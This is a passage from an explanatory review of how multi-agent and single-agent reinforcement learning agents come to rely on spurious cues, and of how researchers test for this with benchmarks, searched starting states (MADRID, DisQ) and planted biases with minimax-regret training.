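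The measure can also be too low. An agent that always chose the same action in training would score zero, even if it would react to an unfamiliar observation. The replacement test is therefore stronger evidence that the agents in the Prediction Game relied on a convention.

Tessera and colleagues also examined three established benchmarks, all with several learners:

- **Hanabi** is a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Agents without memory did nearly as well as agents with it. Mutual information with actions was 69% of its maximum for observations and 32% for memory, so the game seems to require observations but not much memory.
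- **MABrax** has agents control different parts of a simulated robot's body. Agents without memory did better than those with it, and blind agents still earned a fair amount of reward in some tasks.
- **SMAX** is a faster version of SMAC, which the researchers ran with SMACv2's random battles. Memory helped a great deal here. The mutual information was about 22% of its maximum for observations and 33% for memory.

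Tessera and colleagues consider SMACv2 an improvement but would like benchmarks that depend more on observations and memory. Their percentages should be treated with caution because the measure has weaknesses. The study also used only one algorithm, with a separate network for each agent. The comparison of agents with and without memory is easier to interpret because it directly shows how much memory adds to their reward.

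Later work has tried to separate the skills that these tasks require. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) notes that SMACv2 did not include a way to measure how much its hidden information matters, and proposes separate measures for dependence on history, the flow of private information between agents, and coordination. For single agents, *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) selects tasks in which agents earn more reward when they handle hidden information better.

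### How an agent's own habits create a cue

An agent can also stop using an observation because its own habits have made that observation redundant. This is policy confounding, which *Bad Habits* demonstrated with one learner at a time. In its Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but can remember it, and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the right goal, loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 points for every step.

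Once the agent has learned to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because its position indicates which goal to choose. The designer didn't create this correlation, and it would disappear if the agent moved at random.

To break the correlation, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO could no longer reliably choose the correct goal. Early in training, their scores rose both with and without ice, but the scores with ice began to fall once the agents settled on their preferred paths.

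The formal definition compares what the agent normally experiences with what happens when a tester intervenes. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the agent uses. The policy $\pi$ confounds it if, for some state and action, the expected reward differs between the two cases:

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^\pi(do(\Phi(s)), a)$$

Suppose $\Phi(s)$ contains only the agent's position. Reaching the green goal always earns 1 point when the agent follows its usual policy, but if a tester moves the agent there regardless of the signal, the agent may gain or lose a point. A similar difference in what happens next also counts.

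The ice changes the rules of movement, but unlike an unfamiliar maze, it only forces the agent onto paths that were already possible in the original maze. This suggests that keeping a wider range of paths in the training data could help. Agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, coped with the ice when they could store 100,000 past steps but did worse with only 10,000. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones let the PPO agents cope with the ice in this maze, though similar noise was not enough in another.

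### What the advantage function changes

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that a detail of the learning algorithm can also make a difference. Some algorithms make an action more or less likely according to a score. One option is the Q-value, the total reward to expect after the action. Another is the advantage, which subtracts the average value of the situation as the agent represents it:

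$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(\Phi(s))$$

Suau illustrated the difference in Key2Door, where a single agent must fetch a key from one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. The agent normally has the key when it reaches the door, so it may learn to move right on the last square without checking for the key. This table gives the scores for moving right on that square if the agent considers only its location.

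| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key | Q-value with key | Q-value without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, every successful visit encourages the agent to move right, and a visit without the key scores 0, which doesn't discourage the move. With advantages, the rare visit without the key strongly discourages the move, while the common successful visits have less and less effect, so the agent has more reason to check for the key.

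Both scores give the same update on average over unlimited experience. They differ in practice because the algorithm learns from small batches, which may contain few or no visits without the key.

In tests on Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and one other gridworld, PPO agents trained on advantages did well even when forced off their usual paths, while those trained on Q-values did badly. Many versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch, but this removed the benefit. Suau suspects this is why PPO failed in *Bad Habits*, even though PPO normally uses advantages.

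Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments, and neither study tested a team. The result could matter for teams, since the MAPPO agents in *SMACv2* also trained with rescaled advantages. Researchers could test this by training teams with and without rescaling, then forcing one agent off its usual path while its partners can still react.

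## Which starting states expose failures, and how are they found?

Researchers can write starting states that expose failures by hand, sample them, or have a program search for them. All three methods have exposed failures that did not show up in average reward, including own goals by a simulated football team that had trained for 45 days. These methods usually show where agents fail but not which cue misled them, so finding the cue takes further tests.

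### Writing starts by hand

In Overcooked, two players share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. In an ordinary game, players rarely cover the counters with plates or stop moving altogether, so an agent's average reward is a poor measure of how it would cope with either situation.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, adapted unit testing from software engineering to agents trained to play Overcooked. Just as a unit test checks that a program gives the right output for an awkward input, each of their tests puts a trained agent in an awkward situation and checks whether it does the right thing within a time limit. Only one agent was learning in these experiments, because its training partners were fixed models of human players.

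In one test, the partner is already holding a plate, and the agent is in the best position to fetch an onion for a pot that needs one. The agent passes if it puts an onion in the pot. This is the right move whoever the partner is, so this counts as a test of robustness to states. In another test, which measures robustness to partners, the partner insists on delivering the soup it is carrying, and the agent passes if it gets out of the way. A third group of tests also requires memory. For example, the agent may have to notice that its partner has stopped playing, then take over the partner's jobs.

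To write the tests, the researchers listed unusual situations and turned each into a specific kitchen scene where the right move would be obvious to a person. They dropped ambiguous situations, and added others after watching and playing with trained agents. They also made several versions of each test with slightly different positions, because a trained agent's behaviour can depend on details that shouldn't matter. An agent's score is its average success rate over 50 runs.

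A hand-designed planning program passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests, so most of the tests are solvable. No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%.

Knott and colleagues also measured the average reward that each agent earned with 20 partner models it had not trained with. Agents often ranked differently on reward than on the tests. For example, agents whose training episodes began from states in recorded games between people generally passed more tests than agents trained only from the standard start. But among agents trained with partners that imitated people, their average reward was no higher. Among agents trained with partners that planned their moves, it was lower, so choosing by reward alone would have meant rejecting the more robust agents.

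The scores of the partner models themselves show how far the measures can diverge:

| Model of a human player | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates recorded players | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Plans, with settings fitted to recorded players | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The planner earned only about 8% more reward than the imitator but scored almost four times as high on the state tests. The imitator had learned what people do in common situations, which make up most of a game, but had learned little about other situations.

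These results are averages over four kitchens, and the pattern did not hold in some of them. In one of those, agents trained with a planner did worse on the partner tests if they had trained from recorded states. The tests also cover only the failures the researchers thought of, so an agent with a perfect score could still fail in other ways.

A failed test identifies a situation the agent handles badly, but several cues could be responsible. Knott and colleagues mention that trained agents may fail when irrelevant dishes lie on the counters. The agent might use an empty counter as a cue for which job to do next, or it might never have encountered a full one. A matched shift, such as replacing the dishes with another unfamiliar but harmless object, would help distinguish these explanations.

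### Sampling the states that strangers create

Sampling doesn't require testers to imagine every unusual situation. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, used it to study zero-shot coordination, which is cooperation with partners the agent has never met, without further training. Their experiments had several learners. They suspected that agents failed with new partners in Overcooked mainly because the partners led them into unfamiliar states. To test this, they changed how training episodes began:

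1. They took ten agents and paired them in every combination.
2. They recorded the games and saved every tenth state.
3. They trained each agent with a copy of itself, starting each episode from a saved state chosen at random.
4. They repeated the whole process, for ten rounds in total.

The agents trained for as many time steps as agents in an ordinary comparison group. They never trained with each other, so they could not develop shared habits. They practiced only in situations that the other agents created.

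The table shows the average scores of both groups with their own copies and with the other agents in their group.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training, own copy | Ordinary training, new partner | Saved states, own copy | Saved states, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
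| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, scores with new partners were already almost the same as with familiar ones. In the other three, scores with new partners rose sharply, and no pair failed completely any more. The gap between familiar and new partners nearly disappeared in Forced Coordination, and it fell from 104 points to 44 in Counter Circuit and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring.

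Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the original gap came from poor state coverage, meaning that training visited too few of the states that arise with new partners. The remaining gap is still 71 points, but this is partly because the agents also got better at playing with their own copies. With new partners they scored 198, close to the 214 that ordinary agents scored with their own copies.

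However, the saved states came from games among the same ten agents later used as test partners. The experiment therefore shows that agents do better after practising in states that their future partners create. It doesn't show how they would do with people or with agents trained by another method.

### Unfamiliar states or clashing conventions?

Gessler and colleagues use the Button Game to show how unfamiliar states can cause a failure that looks like a clash of conventions. In this game, two learners, Alice and Bob, try to communicate. Alice observes a cat or a dog and presses a button. This lights a bulb, and Bob has to guess the animal from the bulb. If the buttons and bulbs are numbered from 0, button $a$ lights bulb $2a$ for a cat and bulb $2a + 1$ for a dog. With three buttons, the possibilities are:

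| Button | Bulb for a cat | Bulb for a dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |

An even number always means a cat, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice presses, and the two don't need a convention. But if Alice always pressed button 0 in training, Bob has only seen bulbs 0 and 1. If a new Alice presses button 2, she lights a bulb he has learned nothing about.

Each of the ten pairs trained together succeeded as a pair but failed with members of other pairs. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice. The failures also show that the Bobs in the original pairs had relied on a spurious cue, particular bulbs, instead of on whether the number was even or odd. This game is simple enough to leave little room for any other explanation, but kitchen environments rarely are.

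OvercookedV2, the researchers' new version of the benchmark, includes tasks in which conventions do matter. Agents can observe only nearby squares, and in many kitchens only one of them can observe which recipe to cook. Delivering the wrong dish costs 20 points, so scores can be negative. The experiment with saved states gave different results here:

| Kitchen in OvercookedV2 | Ordinary training, own copy | Ordinary training, new partner | Saved states, own copy | Saved states, new partner |
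|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |
| Test-Time Protocol Simple | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

Agents in these kitchens often signal the recipe with an arbitrary action, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. A new partner that uses a different signal will misread this one, however many kitchen states it has practised in. Better coverage of kitchen states helped most in Demo Cook Simple, perhaps because the agent that knows the recipe can show it by putting the right ingredients in the pot, which any partner would interpret in much the same way.

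Training from saved states can therefore help diagnose a failure. If it closes the gap, unfamiliar states were probably responsible. If a large gap remains, clashing conventions become a more likely explanation, although the sampling may also have missed important states. Neither result shows which feature of the state the agents were using.

### Sampling unfamiliar starts for the test itself

*SMACv2* randomises the starts in training and testing alike, but researchers can also save the unfamiliar starts for the test. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration* (2023) did this on three StarCraft maps, with several learners against a scripted enemy. On one map, ten ground units and a flying scout have to destroy a single enemy unit. In training, the scout and the enemy always started together in one of the four corners. The tests changed this in three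 ways:

| Test | Where the scout and the enemy started |
|---|---|
| 1 | Enemy in a corner, scout at a random place nearby |
| 2 | Together, anywhere on the map |
| 3 | Scout near the middle of the map, enemy far away from it |

The other two maps had their own unfamiliar starts. This table gives the win rates from one of the three maps.

| Team | Training starts | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
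| QMIX, no messages | 62.6% | 60.4% | 37.9% | 27.8% |
| NDQ, agents invent their own messages | 88.9% | 68.5% | 19.3% | 0.3% |
| QMIX, agents observe the full state | 96.6% | 94.2% | 55.8% | 60.2% |
| New method, messages help agents reconstruct the full state | 98.0% | 95.6% | 68.6% | 71.4% |

The invented messages helped the NDQ team on familiar starts, but on Tests 2 and 3 NDQ won fewer battles than the team that couldn't communicate. Test 3 was winnable, since two of the teams won most of their battles there.

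Information about the full state did not always help, though. On another map, the new method and both QMIX teams won over 99% of battles from the training starts. On Test 1, the QMIX team without messages still won 63.0%, while the team that observed the full state won 16.2% and the new method won 12.9%. According to the paper's text, the new method had higher win rates on eight of the nine unfamiliar starts, but in the paper's tables it has the highest rate on only five.

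On the map with the scout, comparing Tests 2 and 3 comes close to testing for a specific cue, because the scout's position reveals the enemy's in Test 2 but not in Test 3. NDQ won fewer battles on Test 3 than on Test 2 on all three maps, including this one. That would fit a team whose ground units go wherever the scout is. But Test 3 is also harder because the scout has to find the enemy, and the study did not train teams on the new starts, which would have shown how much harder it is.

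### Searching for a football team's weaknesses

A strong team may cope with nearly every start that testers write or sample. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) use a method called MADRID to search for starts where a team fails. They tested it on TiZero, a football team of ten learned players who each choose their own actions, plus a goalkeeper controlled by the game's built-in program. TiZero learned largely by playing against itself, so the experiment involves several learners, but none of them learns during the search.

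A starting state consists of the positions of 20 players and the ball. MADRID stores the worst starts it has found for TiZero in an archive, which works like a large set of labelled boxes. The researchers divided the pitch into 160 cells, according to where the ball is. They also collected 51 reference policies to compare with TiZero, made up of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the game. The archive has one box for each combination of a cell and a reference policy, which makes 8,160 boxes. The search runs as follows:

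1. Put randomly generated starts in some of the boxes.
2. Pick a stored start and its reference policy, then shift the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. Let the reference policy play against TiZero from the new start. Then let TiZero play against itself from the same start.
4. Calculate how much better the reference policy did than TiZero.
5. Find the box for the new ball position and the same reference policy. Store the new start there if the box is empty or holds a start with a smaller difference.
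6. Return to step 2.

The difference in step 4 is an estimate of regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a situation than the best possible policy would do. Nobody has the best possible policy for football, so MADRID uses the reference policies in its place. For a start $\theta$, a reference policy $\pi_R$ and TiZero's policy $\pi_T$, the estimate is

$$\text{estimated regret} = V^\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

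Here $V^\theta(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ is the average result for $\pi_A$ when it plays against $\pi_B$. A result is 1 if $\pi_A$ scores first, −1 if $\pi_B$ scores first, and 0 if nobody scores within 128 steps. A full game lasts 3,000 steps. Because the results vary by chance, the researchers averaged four runs, which might look like this invented example:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
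|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy against TiZero | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| TiZero against itself | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The estimated regret is $0.75 - (-0.25) = 1$. Apart from chance variation, an estimate based on a suboptimal policy underestimates regret, so a high value means TiZero could have done at least that much better.

The comparison also guards against selecting starts from which no team could do well, since the reference policy would do badly too and the regret would stay low. But the archive keeps the highest estimates, and with only four runs, some starts will get in partly by luck. Testers should rerun the stored starts before relying on any one of them.

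### What the search found

A weaker reference policy did better than TiZero on around 90% of the starting states that MADRID produced. It scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the other runs ended without a goal.

Neither percentage measures how often TiZero fails in ordinary games, because the search selected starts where TiZero does badly. On randomly generated starts, estimated regret was slightly below zero on average, meaning that TiZero did better than the reference policies. Random formations are unfamiliar too, so the failures must depend on something more specific about the archived starts than unfamiliarity alone.

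A second comparison shows the benefit of making small changes to stored starts. Samvelyan and colleagues ran a version of the search that kept the archive but generated every new start from scratch. It did about as well as the full search early on, then fell behind. A start that causes a small problem for TiZero is often close to one that causes a bigger problem, and this version could not move from one to the other.

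The researchers then watched videos of the worst starts and found several kinds of mistake:

- Near the opponent's goal, TiZero often shot from a narrow angle, whereas the reference policies moved to a better position first. It also kept the ball when a teammate had a better chance of scoring.
- It often passed to players who were clearly offside, which gave the other team a free kick. From the same starts, the reference policies kept the ball, ran at the goal and scored.
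- From some starts, its players shot into their own goal without any pressure from the other team. The reference policies counterattacked from the same positions and often scored.
- Its defenders had trouble with opponents who moved slowly with the ball. In one case, an opponent walked past three of them and scored.

Each of these failures has a known better alternative, which a low score alone would not show. The videos also suggest possible cues. TiZero's players sprint all the time, so its defenders presumably met few slow attackers in self-play and may have learned to time their moves by an attacker's usual speed. To test this, researchers could keep the start fixed and vary only the attacker's speed. For offside passes, they could move only the receiving player, shifting them slightly forwards or backwards across the offside line. MADRID changes all 21 positions at once, so its results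 don't show which one matters.

### Choosing starts by the agents' disagreement

Running thousands of episodes can take a lot of computation. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) proposes DisQ, a method for judging whether a starting state is worth testing before running an episode from it. DisQ requires agents that estimate Q-values, the total reward to expect after each action. Agents that learned from the same shared reward should roughly agree on how well an episode will go, so Gross et al. argue that if they disagree strongly, at least one of them is wrong.

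For each agent $i$, DisQ takes the highest Q-value among its actions, given what it observes in state $s$:

$$Q_i^{\max}(s) = \max_a Q_i(o_i(s), a)$$

It then adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| Q_i^{\max}(s) - Q_j^{\max}(s) \right|$$

If one agent expects a total reward of 100 from its best action and the other expects 20, then $D(s) = 80$. With a third agent that expects 90, the total would be $80 + 10 + 70 = 160$. DisQ selects a start for testing if its $D(s)$ is above a threshold $\lambda$, set so that about 90% of the starts in 25 ordinary episodes had a lower $D(s)$.

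The selected episode counts as a failure if its reward is in the lowest 5% of rewards the same team earns from random starts. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of about 5%, which DisQ must exceed to be an improvement.

The researchers combined DisQ with two ways of generating starts. One picks them at random. The other is a genetic algorithm, which takes the two starts with the lowest rewards, mixes their features, adds small random changes and repeats. Using an optimisation method like this to look for failures is called search-based testing, and MADRID is another example of it. All the experiments had several learners, which either shared one network or had a network each. These are some of the failure rates:

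| Task | Networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener | Separate | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread, two agents | Separate | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread, three agents | Shared | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | Separate | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

In Speaker Listener, one agent tells the other which landmark to go to. The genetic algorithm with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes of this task, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. In Simple Spread, the agents have to cover all the landmarks without colliding. DisQ helped in most versions of this task but made both methods worse in the version in the third row.

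It made no useful difference in Knight Wizard Zombies, where a knight and a wizard fight off zombies. The wizard's first moves hardly matter, and the agents' initial positions explained only 0.4% of the variation in reward. In Simple Spread with two agents, they explained 7.0%. That is still a small share, but it leaves out other parts of the start that vary, such as the landmarks.

DisQ also misses disagreements that develop after an episode starts. Gross and colleagues examined 291 failures in Simple Spread with two agents and separate networks. The gap between the agents' estimates was above the threshold at the start in 65 of them, rose above it later in 173, and never did in 53. Checking for gaps throughout the episode would catch more failures, but testers would then have to run every episode, which the method was meant to avoid. DisQ is even less reliable early in training, because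 the agents' estimates are poor.

### What disagreement can't reveal

A low reward doesn't prove that the agents failed to coordinate, since one agent may have played badly. Gross and colleagues acknowledge this and check how often failures involved visible coordination problems. In Simple Spread with separate networks, agents collided in 47.6% of failed episodes and 21.7% of the others. Failures and collisions are clearly linked, but just over half the failures involved no collision.

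A large gap between the agents' estimates of expected reward isn't always a sign of error. In Speaker Listener, the speaker observes which landmark is the goal and the listener doesn't, so their estimates could reasonably differ at the start. If the agents share the network that produces these estimates, the gap can come only from differences in what they observe.

The most serious problem for tests of spurious cues is that two agents can agree and both be wrong. Suppose A and B have both learned to go to the north edge of the five-by-five grid, and the goal is now in the south. If both still expect a reward of 1, then $D(s) = |1 - 1| = 0$ and DisQ skips the start, even though that start would expose the failure. DisQ is therefore better suited to finding cues that mislead one agent than cues that mislead the whole team. When it finds a failure, the gap shows that the agents' expectations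 conflicted, but not which part of the state caused the conflict.

### Working back from a failing start to a cue

Once any of these methods has found a failing start, testers can look for the cue by changing its unusual features back one at a time. Suppose A and B succeed from 95% of their usual starts on the grid, but a search finds one from which they succeed in only 10% of episodes. It is unusual in three ways: A starts north of the goal, B starts in a corner, and the lamp is on the east edge. Here are some invented results:

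| Feature changed back to normal | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| A's starting square | 85% |
| B's starting square | 15% |
| Lamp | 10% |

A's starting square is clearly the most important feature, but A may not have learned to reach the goal from the north, or B may be using A's position to locate the goal. To find out which, the testers could leave A on its unusual square, replay its recorded moves and change only B's observations, so that A appears to be in its normal place. If this change made B reach the goal, B had been relying on A's position. The problem would lie with A if B was already reaching the goal before the change.

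Changing one feature at a time can mislead testers when a failure involves more than one feature. If the agents fail only when A and B both start in unusual places, moving either one back will fix the problem, and each will look like the sole cause. If two features can each cause the failure alone, changing only one back will make no difference. Testers can check for both by starting from a normal state and adding the unusual features singly and in pairs.

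## How strong must a bias in the environment be before agents rely on it?

There is no single threshold. In CoinRun, agents became much more likely to go for the coin once 2% of training levels had it in a random place. In two maze tasks, agents trained in the standard way kept following a cue until it failed in about 10% of training mazes. Each of these experiments had one learner.

Researchers can plant a bias by choosing a cue and setting how often it holds in training. They then test whether the agents follow it. A search for starting states from which agents fail works in the opposite direction, from a failure back to a cue.

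### A bias in training or a distortion in the test

Researchers can plant a correlation in training and remove it for the test. On the five-by-five grid, they might put the goal in the north in 95% of training episodes and then test the agents with southern goals. Because they know the cue, they can also train a second group without it, which shows how hard the test is. Here are some invented success rates:

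| Training | Northern goals | Southern goals |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in the north in 95% of episodes | 96% | 40% |
| Goal equally often in the north and south | 94% | 91% |

The second group loses only 3 points when the goal is in the south, so southern goals are barely harder. The bias in the first group's training therefore accounts for about 53 of the 56 points that group loses.

Alternatively, researchers can train agents normally and distort the environment only during testing, for example by making the ball in Pong drift downwards. This mostly measures how well the agents cope with changed dynamics. An agent that watches the ball but expects it to travel in a straight line may miss, even though it doesn't rely on a spurious cue. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle might do better, because the opponent keeps following the ball as it drifts. The agent that uses the right information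 could then score lower. A distortion exposes reliance on a cue only if it breaks the link between the cue and what it stood for, as freezing the opponent did.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

Experimenters can vary the strength of a planted correlation by changing $\alpha$, the proportion of training episodes in which following the cue does not achieve the goal. At $\alpha = 0$, following the cue always achieves the goal, so the rewards do not favor pursuing the goal over following the cue.

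Langosco and colleagues varied the strength of the bias in CoinRun by training agents with different proportions of randomly placed coins. They counted how often each agent died or got stuck on training levels, and how often it missed the coin and reached the end on levels with randomly placed coins. The first count is a useful check because an agent that had become clumsier would also reach the end without the coin less often.

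Agents missed the coin far less often when it was placed at random in just 2% of training levels, or about 2,000 of the usual 100,000, and higher proportions helped further. The levels already differed in their obstacles and enemies, but this had not taught the agents to look for the coin, because they needed variety in the feature that served as the cue.

Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner of the maze and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising because location was an imperfect cue.

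One possible explanation is that the two experiments used different kinds of exception. The random coins were rare, but an agent that ran straight to the end could miss one and lose the whole reward for that level. The cheese was often outside the exact corner but still nearby, so heading for the corner brought the agent close to it. If this is right, a few exceptions that make the cue useless may reduce an agent's reliance on it more than many exceptions that make it slightly inaccurate. The games also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show whether this explanation is correct.

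### When the cue holds nine times out of ten

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, planted a cue in three grid tasks, each with one learner. The cue held in 90% of training episodes. The table shows the average return (total reward) over five training runs.

| Task | Usual arrangement in training | Arrangement in the test | Standard method | New method |
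|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava-Position | Goal in one particular place | Goal in other places too | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Go to Door | Goal door in the upper wall | Goal door in any wall | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Fetch | Yellow key, distractor of another colour | Any colours | 10.6 | 11.5 |

The agents in this study learned from a reward model instead of the environment's own rewards. The researchers first trained this model, a network that learns to score behaviour from comparisons between recorded runs, and then trained the agents to earn high scores from it. The new method selects the comparisons that should reduce the model's uncertainty most, and sorts the runs into a ranked list.

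In this set-up, the reward model can come to rely on a spurious cue before the agent has learned anything. If the reward model gives high scores for standing at the upper wall, an agent that goes there is doing what its reward encourages. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct and the agent scores poorly on it. A tester who finds an agent at the wrong door should therefore check the reward model as well as the policy.

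The new method roughly doubled the return on Lava-Position, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.01$). The gains on the other two tasks could easily be due to chance. Every method did badly on Go to Door, so that task may have been too hard to learn. The study reports only one bias strength for each of these three tasks, so it can't show how reliance changes as a cue weakens.

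The number of exceptions may matter as well as their proportion. On Lava-Position, the standard method's data contained 538 different runs. If 10% of them broke the cue, the reward model had about 54 exceptions to learn from, compared with roughly 2,000 in CoinRun at 2%. Chen and colleagues also tested the standard method with more data. It still failed in some training runs with six times as many labelled comparisons as the new method, and needed ten times as many to become as consistent.

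Chance also had a large effect. In a simpler task, the agent had to walk to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water rippled as the agent moved and settled when it stopped, so successful runs ended with still water, which a reward model could mistake for the goal. The standard method averaged 12.9 on this task with a standard deviation of 8.2, because some reward models learned the goal and others learned the cue. The strength of a bias may therefore be better understood as changing the probability that training leads to reliance on the cue. Testing only one trained agent at each strength could easily suggest a threshold that doesn't exist.

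### Average reward and minimax regret

Researchers don't always know which cue to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compared two training objectives that deal with rare exceptions differently.

The standard objective is to maximise average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Domain randomisation does this by drawing new levels from the mix throughout training. If $V(\pi; \theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, and $\Lambda$ is the mix, the objective is

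$$\max_\pi \; E_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\,[V(\pi; \theta)]$$

The other objective, minimax regret, is to make the policy's largest regret (its shortfall from the best possible policy) as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_\theta \; \Bigl[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)\Bigr]$$

In practice, an adversary (a program that chooses the training levels) searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the goal, the adversary can keep choosing levels where ignoring it leads to high regret.

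Here is an invented example in which 1% of training episodes have a southern goal. The best possible reward is 1 in every episode.

| Policy | Northern goal | Southern goal | Average in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go north" | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| "Go to the goal", without mistakes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Go to the goal", with some mistakes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The "go north" policy earns an average reward only 0.01 below that of the perfect policy, and more than the policy that makes mistakes. An agent still learning to recognise the goal would therefore earn less than one that ignores the goal and goes north, as long as southern goals made up less than 5% of training. Measured by regret, "go north" is by far the worst of the three policies.

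The study proves a general version of this result. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. Following the cue costs at most $\alpha$ on average, so if

$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

training may end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a southern goal in 1% of episodes would not rule out "go north". The theorem doesn't say that training will find this policy, which also depends on what the network learns most easily.

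A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret avoids this problem. It comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward on any mix of the available levels, including one with only southern goals. This guarantee assumes that the agent observes which level it is in, that the adversary can find the worst levels, and that the reward is correct there.

Training for the worst-case reward instead of the worst-case regret can still fail if some episodes have a goal that no agent can reach. Every policy earns 0 in those episodes, so the worst-case reward is 0 whether the agent goes north or looks for the goal. Regret avoids this problem because, as in MADRID's search, it stays low where no policy can do well.

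### How rare can the exceptions be?

The experiments covered both objectives in three grid mazes with one learner. The proportion of levels that could separate the cue from the goal ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with further runs at 0% and 100%. The agents were then tested on levels chosen to separate the two. The table shows roughly how many such levels domain randomisation needed, with the earlier CoinRun result for comparison.

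| Task | Cue | Exceptions needed in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Dish that usually holds the cheese | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Keys, usually scarcer than chests | About 10% |
| CoinRun | End of the level | 2% or less |

The CoinRun figure is an upper limit because Langosco and colleagues tested no smaller nonzero proportion. The minimax study describes 2% as enough to prevent the failure, whereas Langosco and colleagues say only that 2% greatly improved the agents' behaviour. The tasks differ in more than the cue, so the table doesn't show why some cues are easier to unlearn. However, the tenfold range rules out a single threshold such as "5% is enough". In Cheese on a Dish, training for much longer with domain randomisation made agents only slightly more robust.

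The researchers tried two kinds of adversary. One, robust prioritised level replay, keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. The researchers combined each adversary with two ways of estimating regret. The practical one compares the agent's current reward with the highest it has earned on that level. The ideal one compares it with the best possible reward, which a program calculates by solving the maze.

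In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when only 1% of levels contained exceptions to the bias. ACCEL with the ideal estimate was robust in all three tasks, even when only 0.001% of levels contained exceptions. This result shows what a very good adversary could achieve, but researchers can't expect it in practice because ordinary environments don't come with a program that calculates the best possible reward.

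With the practical estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests. Levels that break the cue have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent rarely earns a high reward there by luck. Suppose it could open all three chests but has never opened more than one, and now opens one each time. Its estimated regret is $1 - 1 = 0$, although its true regret is $3 - 1 = 2$, ignoring any discount for delay. The adversary then doesn't choose the levels where the agent could learn the most.

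The methods also depend on which levels the adversary can reach. Robust prioritised level replay can only repeat levels that it has already drawn, so it can't help if none of them breaks the cue. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into an exception either. With edits that could, ACCEL prevented the failure even though the original mix contained no exceptions. The designer has to give the adversary a way to break the cue, but doesn't have to name it.

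### When skilled agents supply the bias

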